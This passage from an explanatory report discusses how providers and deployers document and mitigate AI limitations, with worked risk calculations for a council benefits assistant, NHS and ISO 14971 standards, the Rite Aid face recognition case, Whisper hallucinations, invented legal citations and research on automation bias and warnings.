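The councils test the assistant on 400 enquiries from all twelve areas and find errors in 16 replies, or 4%. The original council's overall rate was 2.5%, but its neighbours have different rent ceilings and local rules. At 4%, the assistant would write 400 wrong replies a month. A program that compares each reply with the cited rule stops half of them, leaving 200. Reviewers read a quarter of the remaining replies, so they see 50 of the wrong ones. They catch 80% of those, or 40, so 160 wrong replies reach residents.

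As a formula, the number of errors that remain is

replies × error rate × (1 − share stopped by the check) × (1 − share read × share caught)

or 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 160.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Planned value | If better | Errors left | If worse | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's error rate | 4% | 2% | 80 | 6% | 240 |
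| Errors the source check stops | 50% | 75% | 80 | 25% | 240 |
| Replies that reviewers read | 25% | 50% | 120 | 10% | 184 |
| Errors reviewers catch in what they read | 80% | 100% | 150 | 40% | 180 |

The assistant's error rate and the source check matter most, and the reviewers' skill matters least because they never see three-quarters of the replies. Even perfect reviewers would catch only ten more errors a month, so a training course would be a poor use of the budget.

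The two assumptions that matter most are also uncertain. With 16 errors in 400 replies, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6.4%, which would leave between 100 and 256 wrong replies. The estimate that the source check stops half of errors is based on only 16 errors, of which it caught 8. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%, which would leave between 90 and 230 wrong replies. The councils can narrow that range with little effort by running the check on a few hundred replies they already know to be wrong. Specialists would have to grade many more ordinary replies, most of them correct, to narrow the range for the error rate.

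The formula also assumes that reviewers catch errors that have passed the source check as often as they catch errors in general. They may do worse, because a reply that cites the right rule but omits an exception looks well supported both to a program and to a person in a hurry. If reviewers catch only 40% of such errors, the plan leaves 180 wrong replies instead of 160. The difference would be much larger if reviewers read every reply, with 120 wrong replies left instead of 40.

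Choosing which replies to read makes more difference than reading them better. The calculation so far assumes that reviewers read a random quarter. Suppose they instead read the topics with the most known errors, such as exempt savings, and that this quarter contains 60% of the wrong replies. They would then see 120 wrong replies and catch 96, leaving 104, for about the same amount of work. The councils would still need to read a small random sample of the other replies to notice errors on topics they had thought were safe.

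### When the right decision is not to deploy

Nobody can judge whether 160 wrong replies are acceptable without working out how they affect people. Suppose one in ten tells an eligible person that they do not qualify. Those are the 16 replies in the earlier calculation, and they cause four people a month to lose their benefit. The councils had set a limit of one, so the plan fails.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer must then look for further measures. The councils could have reviewers read every reply. That would leave 40 wrong replies and one lost claim a month, which just meets the limit, but staff would again be checking every draft, so the councils would lose the saving the change was meant to produce. The result also depends on reviewers still catching 80% of errors with four times as much to read.

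Restricting the use works better here. When a draft reply says someone does not qualify, the software could pass the enquiry to an adviser, who would answer it without using the draft. If the software recognises 90% of these replies, wrongful refusals sent automatically fall from 16 to 1.6 a month, and lost claims fall to about five a year, plus any caused by advisers' mistakes. People who do not qualify will wait longer for an answer, but the others can still get a reply at once.

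If no further measure is practicable, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to weigh the benefits against the remaining risk. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, and neither redesigning the device nor narrowing its use would help, the manufacturer must abandon it. Likewise, the councils should not deploy the assistant if the software cannot recognise refusals reliably, or if making the assistant safe takes more staff time than answering the enquiries by hand.

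They also need to compare the assistant with their current service. If advisers working with drafts already cause six lost claims a month across the twelve councils, keeping the current arrangement would harm more people than a plan that causes four. The councils' limit would then be stricter than anything they have achieved. They might still keep it as a target, but they could no longer reject the plan on the grounds that it would make residents worse off. The comparison should also cover who bears the harm, because faster replies save many people a few days, while a wrongful refusal can cause one family to lose its home.

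The last check is on the total risk. Van Vroonhoven points out that several small risks, each acceptable alone, can combine into a large one. If the entries on savings, Somali, out-of-date law and care leavers each still led to one lost claim a month, every entry would meet the limit, but four people a month would lose their benefit.

### Setting a trigger and reopening the entry

The plan is based on a forecast, so the councils need to decide in advance what would show it to be wrong. They expect reviewers to catch about 40 errors a month. If that forecast is right, reviewers would catch 60 or more by chance in well under 1% of months, so 60 is a reasonable threshold for acting. The plan should also state what to do at that point and who can order it. For example, the head of benefits advice could stop automatic replies the same day and return to checking every draft.

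If reviewers catch only 20 errors, the assistant may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. The councils can find out which by adding a few replies with known errors to the queue each month and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Complaints, new court rulings and other users' experience also matter. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to actively collect such information, then review whether it reveals a new hazard or shows that an earlier risk estimate was wrong.

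Every entry needs another review when the model is updated, even if the new version is better. Suppose an update cuts the assistant's error rate from 4% to 3%, but the remaining errors are subtler and the source check stops only a quarter of them. The number of wrong replies that reach residents rises from 160 to 180, although a council that read only the provider's announcement of a lower error rate would expect it to fall.

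### Passing a hazard log from supplier to hospital

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards that divide this work between provider and deployer. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to hospitals, GP practices and other organisations that use it. Both standards date from 2009, and their current versions date from 2018.

Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer and produces a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which sets out the argument that the product is safe enough. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that any health organisation considering the product can ask for these documents and should receive them. A hospital must then do its own assessment under DCB0160 instead of just filing the manufacturer's log.

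NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* shows how to plan for the limitations of AI note-taking tools. It asks hospitals to assign a clinical safety officer, obtain the supplier's safety case, and write their own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan. It lists possible hazards, such as software recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. It also suggests questions for the supplier, including whether the product removes extended silences from the recording and whether it can handle speakers with aphasia. A stroke clinic needs to ask both questions because Whisper can invent text during long pauses.

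For that clinic, the supplier's hazard log might list "note contains words nobody spoke", with a speech detector as the control. The hospital's officer would add that many patients at this clinic pause for several seconds between words, test whether the detector works with those pauses, and record how doctors will check for invented words that still reach the note. If the supplier had left the hazard out, the hospital would have to add it to its own log, and would have good reason to ask what else was missing.

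NHS England also wants hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and compare the results with the supplier's figures. Pilots may last up to four months and do not exempt anyone from the rules. These requirements are sensible, but the main safeguard against errors in the notes is that users review and approve every output. This depends on users paying attention, and NHS England lists overreliance and automation bias among the risks that hospitals must mitigate.

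The outside checks are also weak. Suppliers certify themselves for the national registry of these tools, and NHS England checks only whether their submissions are complete. Official descriptions of the legal duty differ. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* describes DCB0160 as mandatory for NHS organisations. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must still only "have regard to" both standards, although changes to the law mean future versions could bind both them and software suppliers.

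For that review, NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 with manufacturers, health organisations and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory risk management and identified gaps, including in AI governance. They also said the ways of enforcing the standards were insufficient. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026. Until NHS England publishes the example hazard logs it has promised for AI note-taking, a small GP practice has to write its own or ask its regional health board for help.

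### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, covers many of the same topics for all kinds of AI systems. It is voluntary and has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation identifies its risks under Map, tests them under Measure and decides what to do about them under Manage.

The suggested actions in NIST's *Measure* help most with the parts of a plan that organisations tend to leave vague. They include setting acceptable limits for performance, suggesting what to do if the system exceeds them, and comparing performance before and after deployment. Organisations should also regularly assess whether their existing controls work, with help from people who did not develop the system. For the councils, that means asking someone outside the project team to review the source check's success rate each year.

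NIST also asks organisations to document any risk they have identified but will not measure, and to justify the decision. The councils would then have to record that they have no figure for P2, the share of people who give up after a wrongful refusal, and explain why. A reader could then see that "four people a month" depends partly on a guess.

Under Manage, the organisation decides whether deployment should go ahead and documents the residual risks for buyers and end users. The framework lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as responses but, unlike ISO 14971, doesn't rank safer design above a warning. An organisation could therefore follow the framework and complete all the documents while choosing a warning every time. The two work well together because ISO 14971 provides the order of measures and the NIST framework provides the detail on measurement. NIST is now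 updating the framework, so some of this may change.

### Rite Aid's face recognition

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from at least 2012 until 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. The FTC's account shows how a deployer can receive a warning and still have no mitigation plan.

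Rite Aid kept a watchlist of tens of thousands of people it accused of committing or attempting crimes in its stores. When a camera appeared to recognise one of them, employees received an alert on their phones. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

The first supplier had stated in writing that it did not guarantee that its face recognition was accurate or reliable. It also disclaimed responsibility for false identifications. According to the FTC, Rite Aid didn't ask whether anyone had tested the system. Rite Aid knew about the false matches by the time it approached a second supplier, but again didn't ask for accuracy results.

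The supplier's disclaimer was a poor description of a limitation. It included no error rate and no conditions under which the system failed, and the supplier's lawyers presumably wrote it to avoid being sued. But Rite Aid could see from it that the supplier would not vouch for the system's accuracy. A planner could have entered "accuracy unknown" in a register and listed a test as the next step.

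Rite Aid also received a more specific warning from a supplier, which said that photo quality was extremely important and that an entry without a good photo was "not useful". Rite Aid responded by setting standards for images. But it also told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the FTC alleges that stores regularly added blurred pictures taken in poor light. Rite Aid had written the limitation into its policy, but it did not enforce the policy and gave staff a target that conflicted with it.

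Estimating likelihood would have exposed the main problem early, because very few customers in any store are on a watchlist. Suppose cameras scan a million customers, 100 of whom are on the list. If the software wrongly matches one customer in a thousand, it produces about 1,000 false alerts and at most 100 correct ones. Even with software this accurate, an employee who confronts everyone it flags will confront the wrong person more than nine times out of ten.

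The alerts contained clear evidence of failure. In one five-day period, a single image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. Another image, which staff in the Bronx had added in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area. Four of these alerts placed the same person in New York and California stores within 24 hours. Rite Aid could have seen that something was wrong without knowing who the customers were. A rule that suspended any image after matches in two distant cities on the same day would have taken little effort to add.

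The FTC says that Rite Aid did not track false matches or keep accurate records of what happened after alerts. One later system let employees report a "bad match", and Rite Aid required them to do so, but the FTC's announcement says the company did nothing to ensure that they did. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and made some leave without their medicine. The FTC alleges that this was especially likely to happen to Black, Asian and Latino customers, and to women.

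No court has ruled on these allegations. Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023) reports that Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the face recognition allegations, which it described as concerning a pilot in a limited number of stores. The company settled without admitting or denying them. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms derived from them. The company must prove that any other biometric surveillance system is accurate before deploying it. It must also shut a system down if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies are contributing to a risk of harm, which is the kind of trigger it had lacked.

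### Who is responsible when the deployer does nothing?

The FTC brought its case against Rite Aid, which had chosen the stores and the watchlist and told employees to confront people. The supplier's disclaimer didn't protect Rite Aid, and the FTC cited it as one reason the company should have tested the system. Customers had little chance to protect themselves, because Rite Aid told employees not to reveal that it was using face recognition.

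English hospitals are in a similar position. In its guidance on note-taking tools, NHS England warns that a hospital may owe patients a "non-delegable" duty of care, one it cannot pass to a contractor. If nobody can establish that another party is liable, or the supplier has too little insurance, the hospital may have to pay. It could still sue the supplier, and a clear contract would help. NHS England adds that there is little case law, so hospitals cannot be sure how a court would divide liability.

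Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. A deployer that ignores a limitation stated in those instructions could therefore break the law even if no one has been harmed.

Disclosing a limitation does not end a provider's responsibility. Under ISO 14971 and Article 9, a provider relies on information only after it has done what it can through design and protective measures. A company that could stop its transcription tool from producing text during silence, but instead adds a sentence to the manual, has skipped the more effective measures. Providers are also better placed than deployers to discover limitations. A supplier can test its face recognition on thousands of people once and give every customer the results, while a single shop would struggle to run such a test.

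The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party knows and can change. The provider is responsible for faults it could reasonably have removed, and for describing the remaining faults in enough detail for a deployer to act on. The deployer is responsible for deciding whether the system is safe enough for its own use, and for the people it exposes to the system. If the provider says only that it guarantees nothing, a deployer that cannot run its own test should choose another product or do without one.

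A small organisation may object that it lacks the staff to test a product and the bargaining power to demand results. That is a good reason to share testing, for example through one evaluation on behalf of all twelve councils, and for regulators to check more than whether a form is complete. It is a weaker reason to use the system anyway, because a customer wrongly ordered out of a shop has even less power to test it.

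## Do operators know the limitations that have been documented?

Many mitigation plans rely on a person to catch whatever the other measures miss. But a benefits adviser has to know to look for the exceptions in a reply about savings, and a doctor has to know that a note may contain invented text. Documenting a limitation doesn't help if the operator never receives the warning, doesn't read it, doesn't understand what it means for the work, or doesn't apply it.

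An organisation can find out where its own warnings get lost. Suppose the twelve councils send advisers the four-line summary of the register, then question and observe 40 of them (the results are invented):

| Break | How the councils detect it | Advisers lost | Advisers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrives | Ask whether they received the summary | 8 | 32 |
| Not read | Check who opened it | 8 | 24 |
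| Not understood | Show them a draft about injury compensation and ask what they would check | 6 | 18 |
| Not applied | Add faulty drafts to their normal work and see whether they check the exceptions | 9 | 9 |

Only 9 of the 40 do the check. A manager who saw just that figure might rewrite the summary in plainer words, but this would directly help only the 6 who had read it and misunderstood it.

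Like that final figure, most published evidence shows that people used a system against advice or failed to check its output, but not why. Operators can also learn about a limitation from colleagues, the news or a bad experience, so a doctor who has never opened a model card may still know that the software can produce made-up information.

### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI's model card for Whisper advises against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", as quoted by Data Phoenix. This advice may apply to a company building a medical note-taking tool, because doctors make decisions based on the notes. But the company could honestly conclude that the advice doesn't apply, because the tool itself makes no decisions.

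The strength of the warning also depends on where a company gets the model. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox that OpenAI prohibits certain high-stakes uses of Whisper on its paid platform, while the card for the free version only recommends against them. Microsoft's catalogue page, *openai-whisper-large*, allows such uses but advises using the model "with caution in high-risk domains".

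None of these warnings includes a rate for invented text. Koenecke and colleagues measured one by running their clips through Whisper twice, a few weeks apart, in spring 2023, because invented text often changes between runs while correct text stays much the same. For example, one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers checked such differences by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. They classed 38% of the inventions as harmful because the text described violence, made up facts about people or implied a false authority.

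The true rate in these clips may be higher than 1.4%, since the method misses any invention that Whisper repeats word for word. The rate may be lower in ordinary consultations, because people with aphasia recorded about 40% of the clips. The clips averaged ten seconds, so at a rate of 1.4%, about five of the roughly 360 clips in an hour of speech would contain invented text. This may help explain why a University of Michigan researcher found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, according to the Associated Press story *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, published by ABC News.

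In the same October 2024 investigation, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. The tool erased the original audio, so doctors who doubted a sentence could check it only against their memory. The reporters relied mainly on engineers and researchers and did not survey doctors. The case shows that hospitals used Whisper despite OpenAI's advice, but not whether the doctors had received, read or understood any warning.

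Some doctors may not know that the advice concerns their software. Zolkepli points out that developers have trained other speech recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so a defect in Whisper can spread to products with other names.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted Whisper's internal activity while it processed a recording. This cut the share of non-speech recordings for which Whisper large-v3 invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Buyers also have better guidance, such as NHS England's advice to ask suppliers about silences and speakers with aphasia. But a doctor cannot tell from a note on the screen whether the vendor has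 installed a fix or the hospital has asked those questions.

Auditors in Ontario found that AI note-taking tools intended for the province's doctors had produced incorrect, incomplete or hallucinated information, according to a Canadian news item reposted on home.social's *#aihallucinations* page in May 2026.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have had far more warning than doctors. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled expecting the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Courts then issued orders on the use of AI, and lawyers could consult formal ethics opinions and take courses. The problem persisted despite all of these, as Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

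Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known count. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The total includes cases involving people who represented themselves, many of whom have probably never seen a warning written for lawyers.

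The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI tools, noted that his database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, so he added 150 over the next six weeks. He had recorded only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters.

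Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools. Liu and colleagues found no consistent improvement across eight generations of ChatGPT, but they tested default models without the checking features that a legal product may add. Lawyers may also have become more careful. The count cannot show how much each factor contributed, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many errors they remove before filing.

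The evidence also does not show that most lawyers ignore the warnings. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 63% of lawyers said they had used AI at work. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, but Vaquill counted only 1,492 American cases, some involving people without a lawyer. Charlotin told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

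### What lawyers told the judges

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025) draws on court records from dozens of cases in which lawyers explained their use of AI. Their explanations include examples of several breaks.

Some lawyers said they had received no warning. A California lawyer, fined $10,000 for a brief full of fabricated quotations, told the court he "had not been aware" that generative AI frequently invents legal sources. A New York lawyer said he had no idea that such tools could fabricate cases.

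Others misunderstood which product they were using. A Louisiana lawyer said she had checked her citations in Westlaw Precision, which she thought was an ordinary legal database, and learned only later that it included AI-assisted research. Lawyers in the early cases often made a similar mistake about chatbots, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). Someone who makes this mistake may know that AI invents cases and still see no reason to check the citations.

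Lawyers most often blamed an assistant. One Texas lawyer said that his law clerk had drafted a filing with AI without telling him. In such cases, the person who signs the document may know about the limitation but not know that AI was used, and the person who used the tool may have had no training.

A lawyer in Washington, DC, admitted to the court that he had "failed to heed the warning provided by Lexis". He had used the company's AI assistant since the previous summer and "never had a problem". Lawyers in Michigan said they normally verified AI output but had missed errors when their internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline.

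These statements are weak evidence of what lawyers knew. 404 Media chose cases with a formal explanation or apology, and a lawyer facing a fine has a reason to claim ignorance rather than carelessness. Some have given false explanations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a US government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft he had filed by mistake, without disclosing that an AI tool had produced them. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes another case, in which lawyers at first denied using unchecked AI and later admitted it.

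### Lawyers who certainly had the warning

Training records are better evidence than excuses of whether operators knew about a limitation. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for invented and misquoted authorities in an emergency motion. The firm's training told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", Wilbur reports. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use the firm's AI tools, and the firm tracked who had done so, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. The lawyers had therefore presumably received the warning, at least if they used the firm's own tools. But completing a module does not prove that someone understood it. The firm's ordinary citation check also missed the errors, which the opposing lawyers found.

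A Delaware case is a clearer example of an operator who probably knew about a limitation but did not act on it. In January 2026, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief with fabricated quotations and descriptions of the law that the cited cases did not support. According to Brinsa, the partner chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, led training on the subject, and was running a pilot of the AI search tool he used on the brief. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself. The court fined him $2,500 in November but declined to order more AI training, which it considered redundant because he taught the subject.

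His correction suggests a problem with understanding too. In her July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) noted that he had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place. One sentence still cited a real decision for the idea that company fiduciaries' financial interests usually align with those of their companies, but the decision concerned the use of corporate money for personal benefit. He had insisted that the authorities "are real". Someone who has learned that AI invents cases may check only whether each case exists, but a real case can also fail to support the claim.

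Repeat offenders are the clearest evidence that knowing about AI errors is not enough to prevent them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes an April 2026 ruling in which a court threatened to refer a Pennsylvania lawyer for discipline if he submitted material containing such errors "for a third time". A lawyer whom a court has already sanctioned for AI errors cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of them.

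Other lawyers use the same knowledge well. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington State's code. The first answer was wrong, but by "babysitting" ChatGPT, the defender found the right section relatively quickly. Successes like this do not appear in a database of court decisions.

### Surveys and interviews

Court records cover only people who were caught, so surveys and interviews should give a fairer picture of what operators know. The evidence on clinicians is thin. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with Dutch clinicians and AI experts from Mingels's earlier study. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their own work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures.

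An operator may understand a documented limitation and still not know what to do about it. For example, an expert might report that a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 80%. A nurse would have to work out that the model misses one in five patients with sepsis, and would still need to know whether to order a blood test when it gives no alert.

Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians learned by experimenting with systems and largely left trust and accountability to their institutions. They reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. If clinicians assume that the hospital has already checked a tool, they have less reason to read about its weaknesses. But interviews with 16 people in one country cannot establish how common this is, and they did not test whether the clinicians knew the limitations of any particular system. The two papers use the same interviews,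 so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Researchers have questioned many more people about driver-assistance systems, which also have written limitations and which users may also overestimate. In 2018, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, published a University of Iowa survey of more than a thousand owners of recent cars. Nearly 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring did not know its limitations or held false beliefs about it, for example that it could reliably detect bicycles and pedestrians. Forward-collision warning only alerts the driver, while automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. Nearly 40% of owners with these two systems confused them or did not know their limitations.

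New cars come with a manual, so lack of access to the information probably explains little of this. The survey cannot show how many owners never read the relevant pages and how many misunderstood or forgot them.

Experience does not reliably correct such beliefs. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems that require the driver's constant attention. Among them, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Some of these drivers may have misunderstood the system, while others may have known the rule but thought it too cautious.

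Surveys of workers who use language models have the same difficulty. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. These figures measure behaviour rather than knowledge, since an employee who skips a check may not know that the model invents facts, or may know and be in a hurry. A more useful survey would show workers several outputs from the tool they use and ask which parts they would check, and why.

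### Why the knowledge gets lost

Most documentation is not written for the people who operate the system. OpenAI's model card for Whisper shows software developers how to adjust a silence threshold, which a doctor cannot do. Even the attributes that American health-record software had to make available to clinicians were of little use to most clinicians during patient care, according to the software's developers.

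The people who receive the documents also have little reason to pass them on. A hospital's supplier sends its safety file to a purchasing team or a safety officer, who uses it to decide whether to buy the product. After the purchase, somebody else trains the staff, often with the supplier's own material. In the Rite Aid case, a supplier had disclaimed accuracy in writing, but the employees who confronted customers depended on head office to tell them about the risk of false matches. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to train employees adequately about such matches.

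Names and advertising reach far more people than model cards do. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave more than 2,000 drivers only the names of five driver-assistance systems. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% of the drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Some had presumably heard about Tesla in the news, so the name may not account for the whole difference.

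Lawyers have received similarly mixed messages about AI products. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations while its assistant was still making errors, and the Louisiana lawyer trusted an AI product partly because it had the Westlaw name. A lawyer who sees both the advertisement and a small warning under the search box has to decide which to believe.

Operators' knowledge also goes out of date when a provider changes the model. Suppose a lawyer tested free ChatGPT in mid-2024, when Liu and colleagues found that it invented about one citation in 80, and decided that checking a sample was enough. By late 2025, the default model was inventing about one in 15. Nothing on the screen would have shown the lawyer that checking a sample was no longer enough.

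Even when the model stays the same, a long run of correct output can persuade operators that a warning was exaggerated. If one citation in 80 is invented and the errors are independent, a lawyer who carefully checks the first 50 has a 53% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.9875^50). If the only warning was that "AI may make mistakes", the lawyer could reasonably take 50 good citations as a sign that this tool doesn't make them. A lawyer who had read "about 1 in 80" would expect that result about half the time and know that the next 50 still needed checking.

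## What makes operators act on a known limitation?

Even a lawyer who knows that a tool invents about one citation in 80 may not check the next 50. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias and first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence makes an error of commission, while one who misses a case of sepsis because no alert appeared makes an error of omission.

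Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

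*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made people less accurate than they were without AI.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The study didn't involve AI, but an operator who checks mostly correct drafts for errors faces a similar task.

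One reason operators don't act on a known limitation is that checking rarely finds an error. If each check takes three minutes, an operator finds an error every six minutes on average when half of the system's outputs are wrong, but only every five hours when one in 100 is wrong. An operator with a queue of work may reasonably wonder whether those five hours are well spent. As a system becomes more reliable, operators may therefore check less, and each remaining error can become more likely to get through.

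### Better judgement or general distrust?

A warning can make people reject more wrong outputs in two ways. It can improve discrimination, so that they reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Or it can lower their trust in everything the system produces. The difference is easy to see with invented counts for an adviser who reviews 100 draft replies, 20 of them wrong:

| | Wrong drafts rejected (of 20) | Correct drafts rejected (of 80) |
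|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8 | 8 |
| Warning that lowers trust in general | 14 | 32 |
| Warning that improves discrimination | 14 | 8 |

With either warning, the adviser catches six more errors. But general distrust also makes the adviser rewrite 24 good drafts, because it raises the rejection rate by 30 percentage points for wrong and correct drafts alike. A manager who counted only the errors caught would rate the two warnings equally.

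Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the output, but few measured whether people doubted it or tried to check it. Lower reliance on wrong answers is an improvement only if reliance on right answers does not also fall.

### Standing notices

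The easiest measure is a permanent notice that the system can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three written cases, then read advice, apparently from ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. Students who also saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

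That result is less damning than the title suggests. The students already ignored most of the advice, so the notice could not reduce their trust much. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the experiment could not measure whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) could measure it, and found a more favourable result. The researchers recruited 400 Americans online to answer two questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of objects in two pictures. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. For a fourth, they removed the final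 answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning.

These are the results for the law questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's own answer:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Standing notice | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% |

People who saw the notice accepted more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. Highlighting and removing the answer made people reject more wrong advice, but they seemed to reject more right advice too. Only the notice significantly improved the balance between the two, and no measure did so on the picture questions. The session took about ten minutes, so nobody had time to get used to the notice, as people do when they see the same sentence under every answer for a year.

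Other evidence suggests that warnings can have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when they had been told the system was unreliable, and so did experts. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

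### Warnings about a particular risk

Operators can do more with a warning that tells them where to look for errors. Blanchard and colleagues consider such warnings more promising, mainly because of an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. People worked with AI on three kinds of task, including spotting fake reviews, and some read short descriptions of the cases in which the AI tended to fail. The descriptions improved discrimination, because they helped people catch the AI's errors and rely on it where it did well. A good register entry contains similar information.

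A warning can also appear only on a suspicious output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three other language models.

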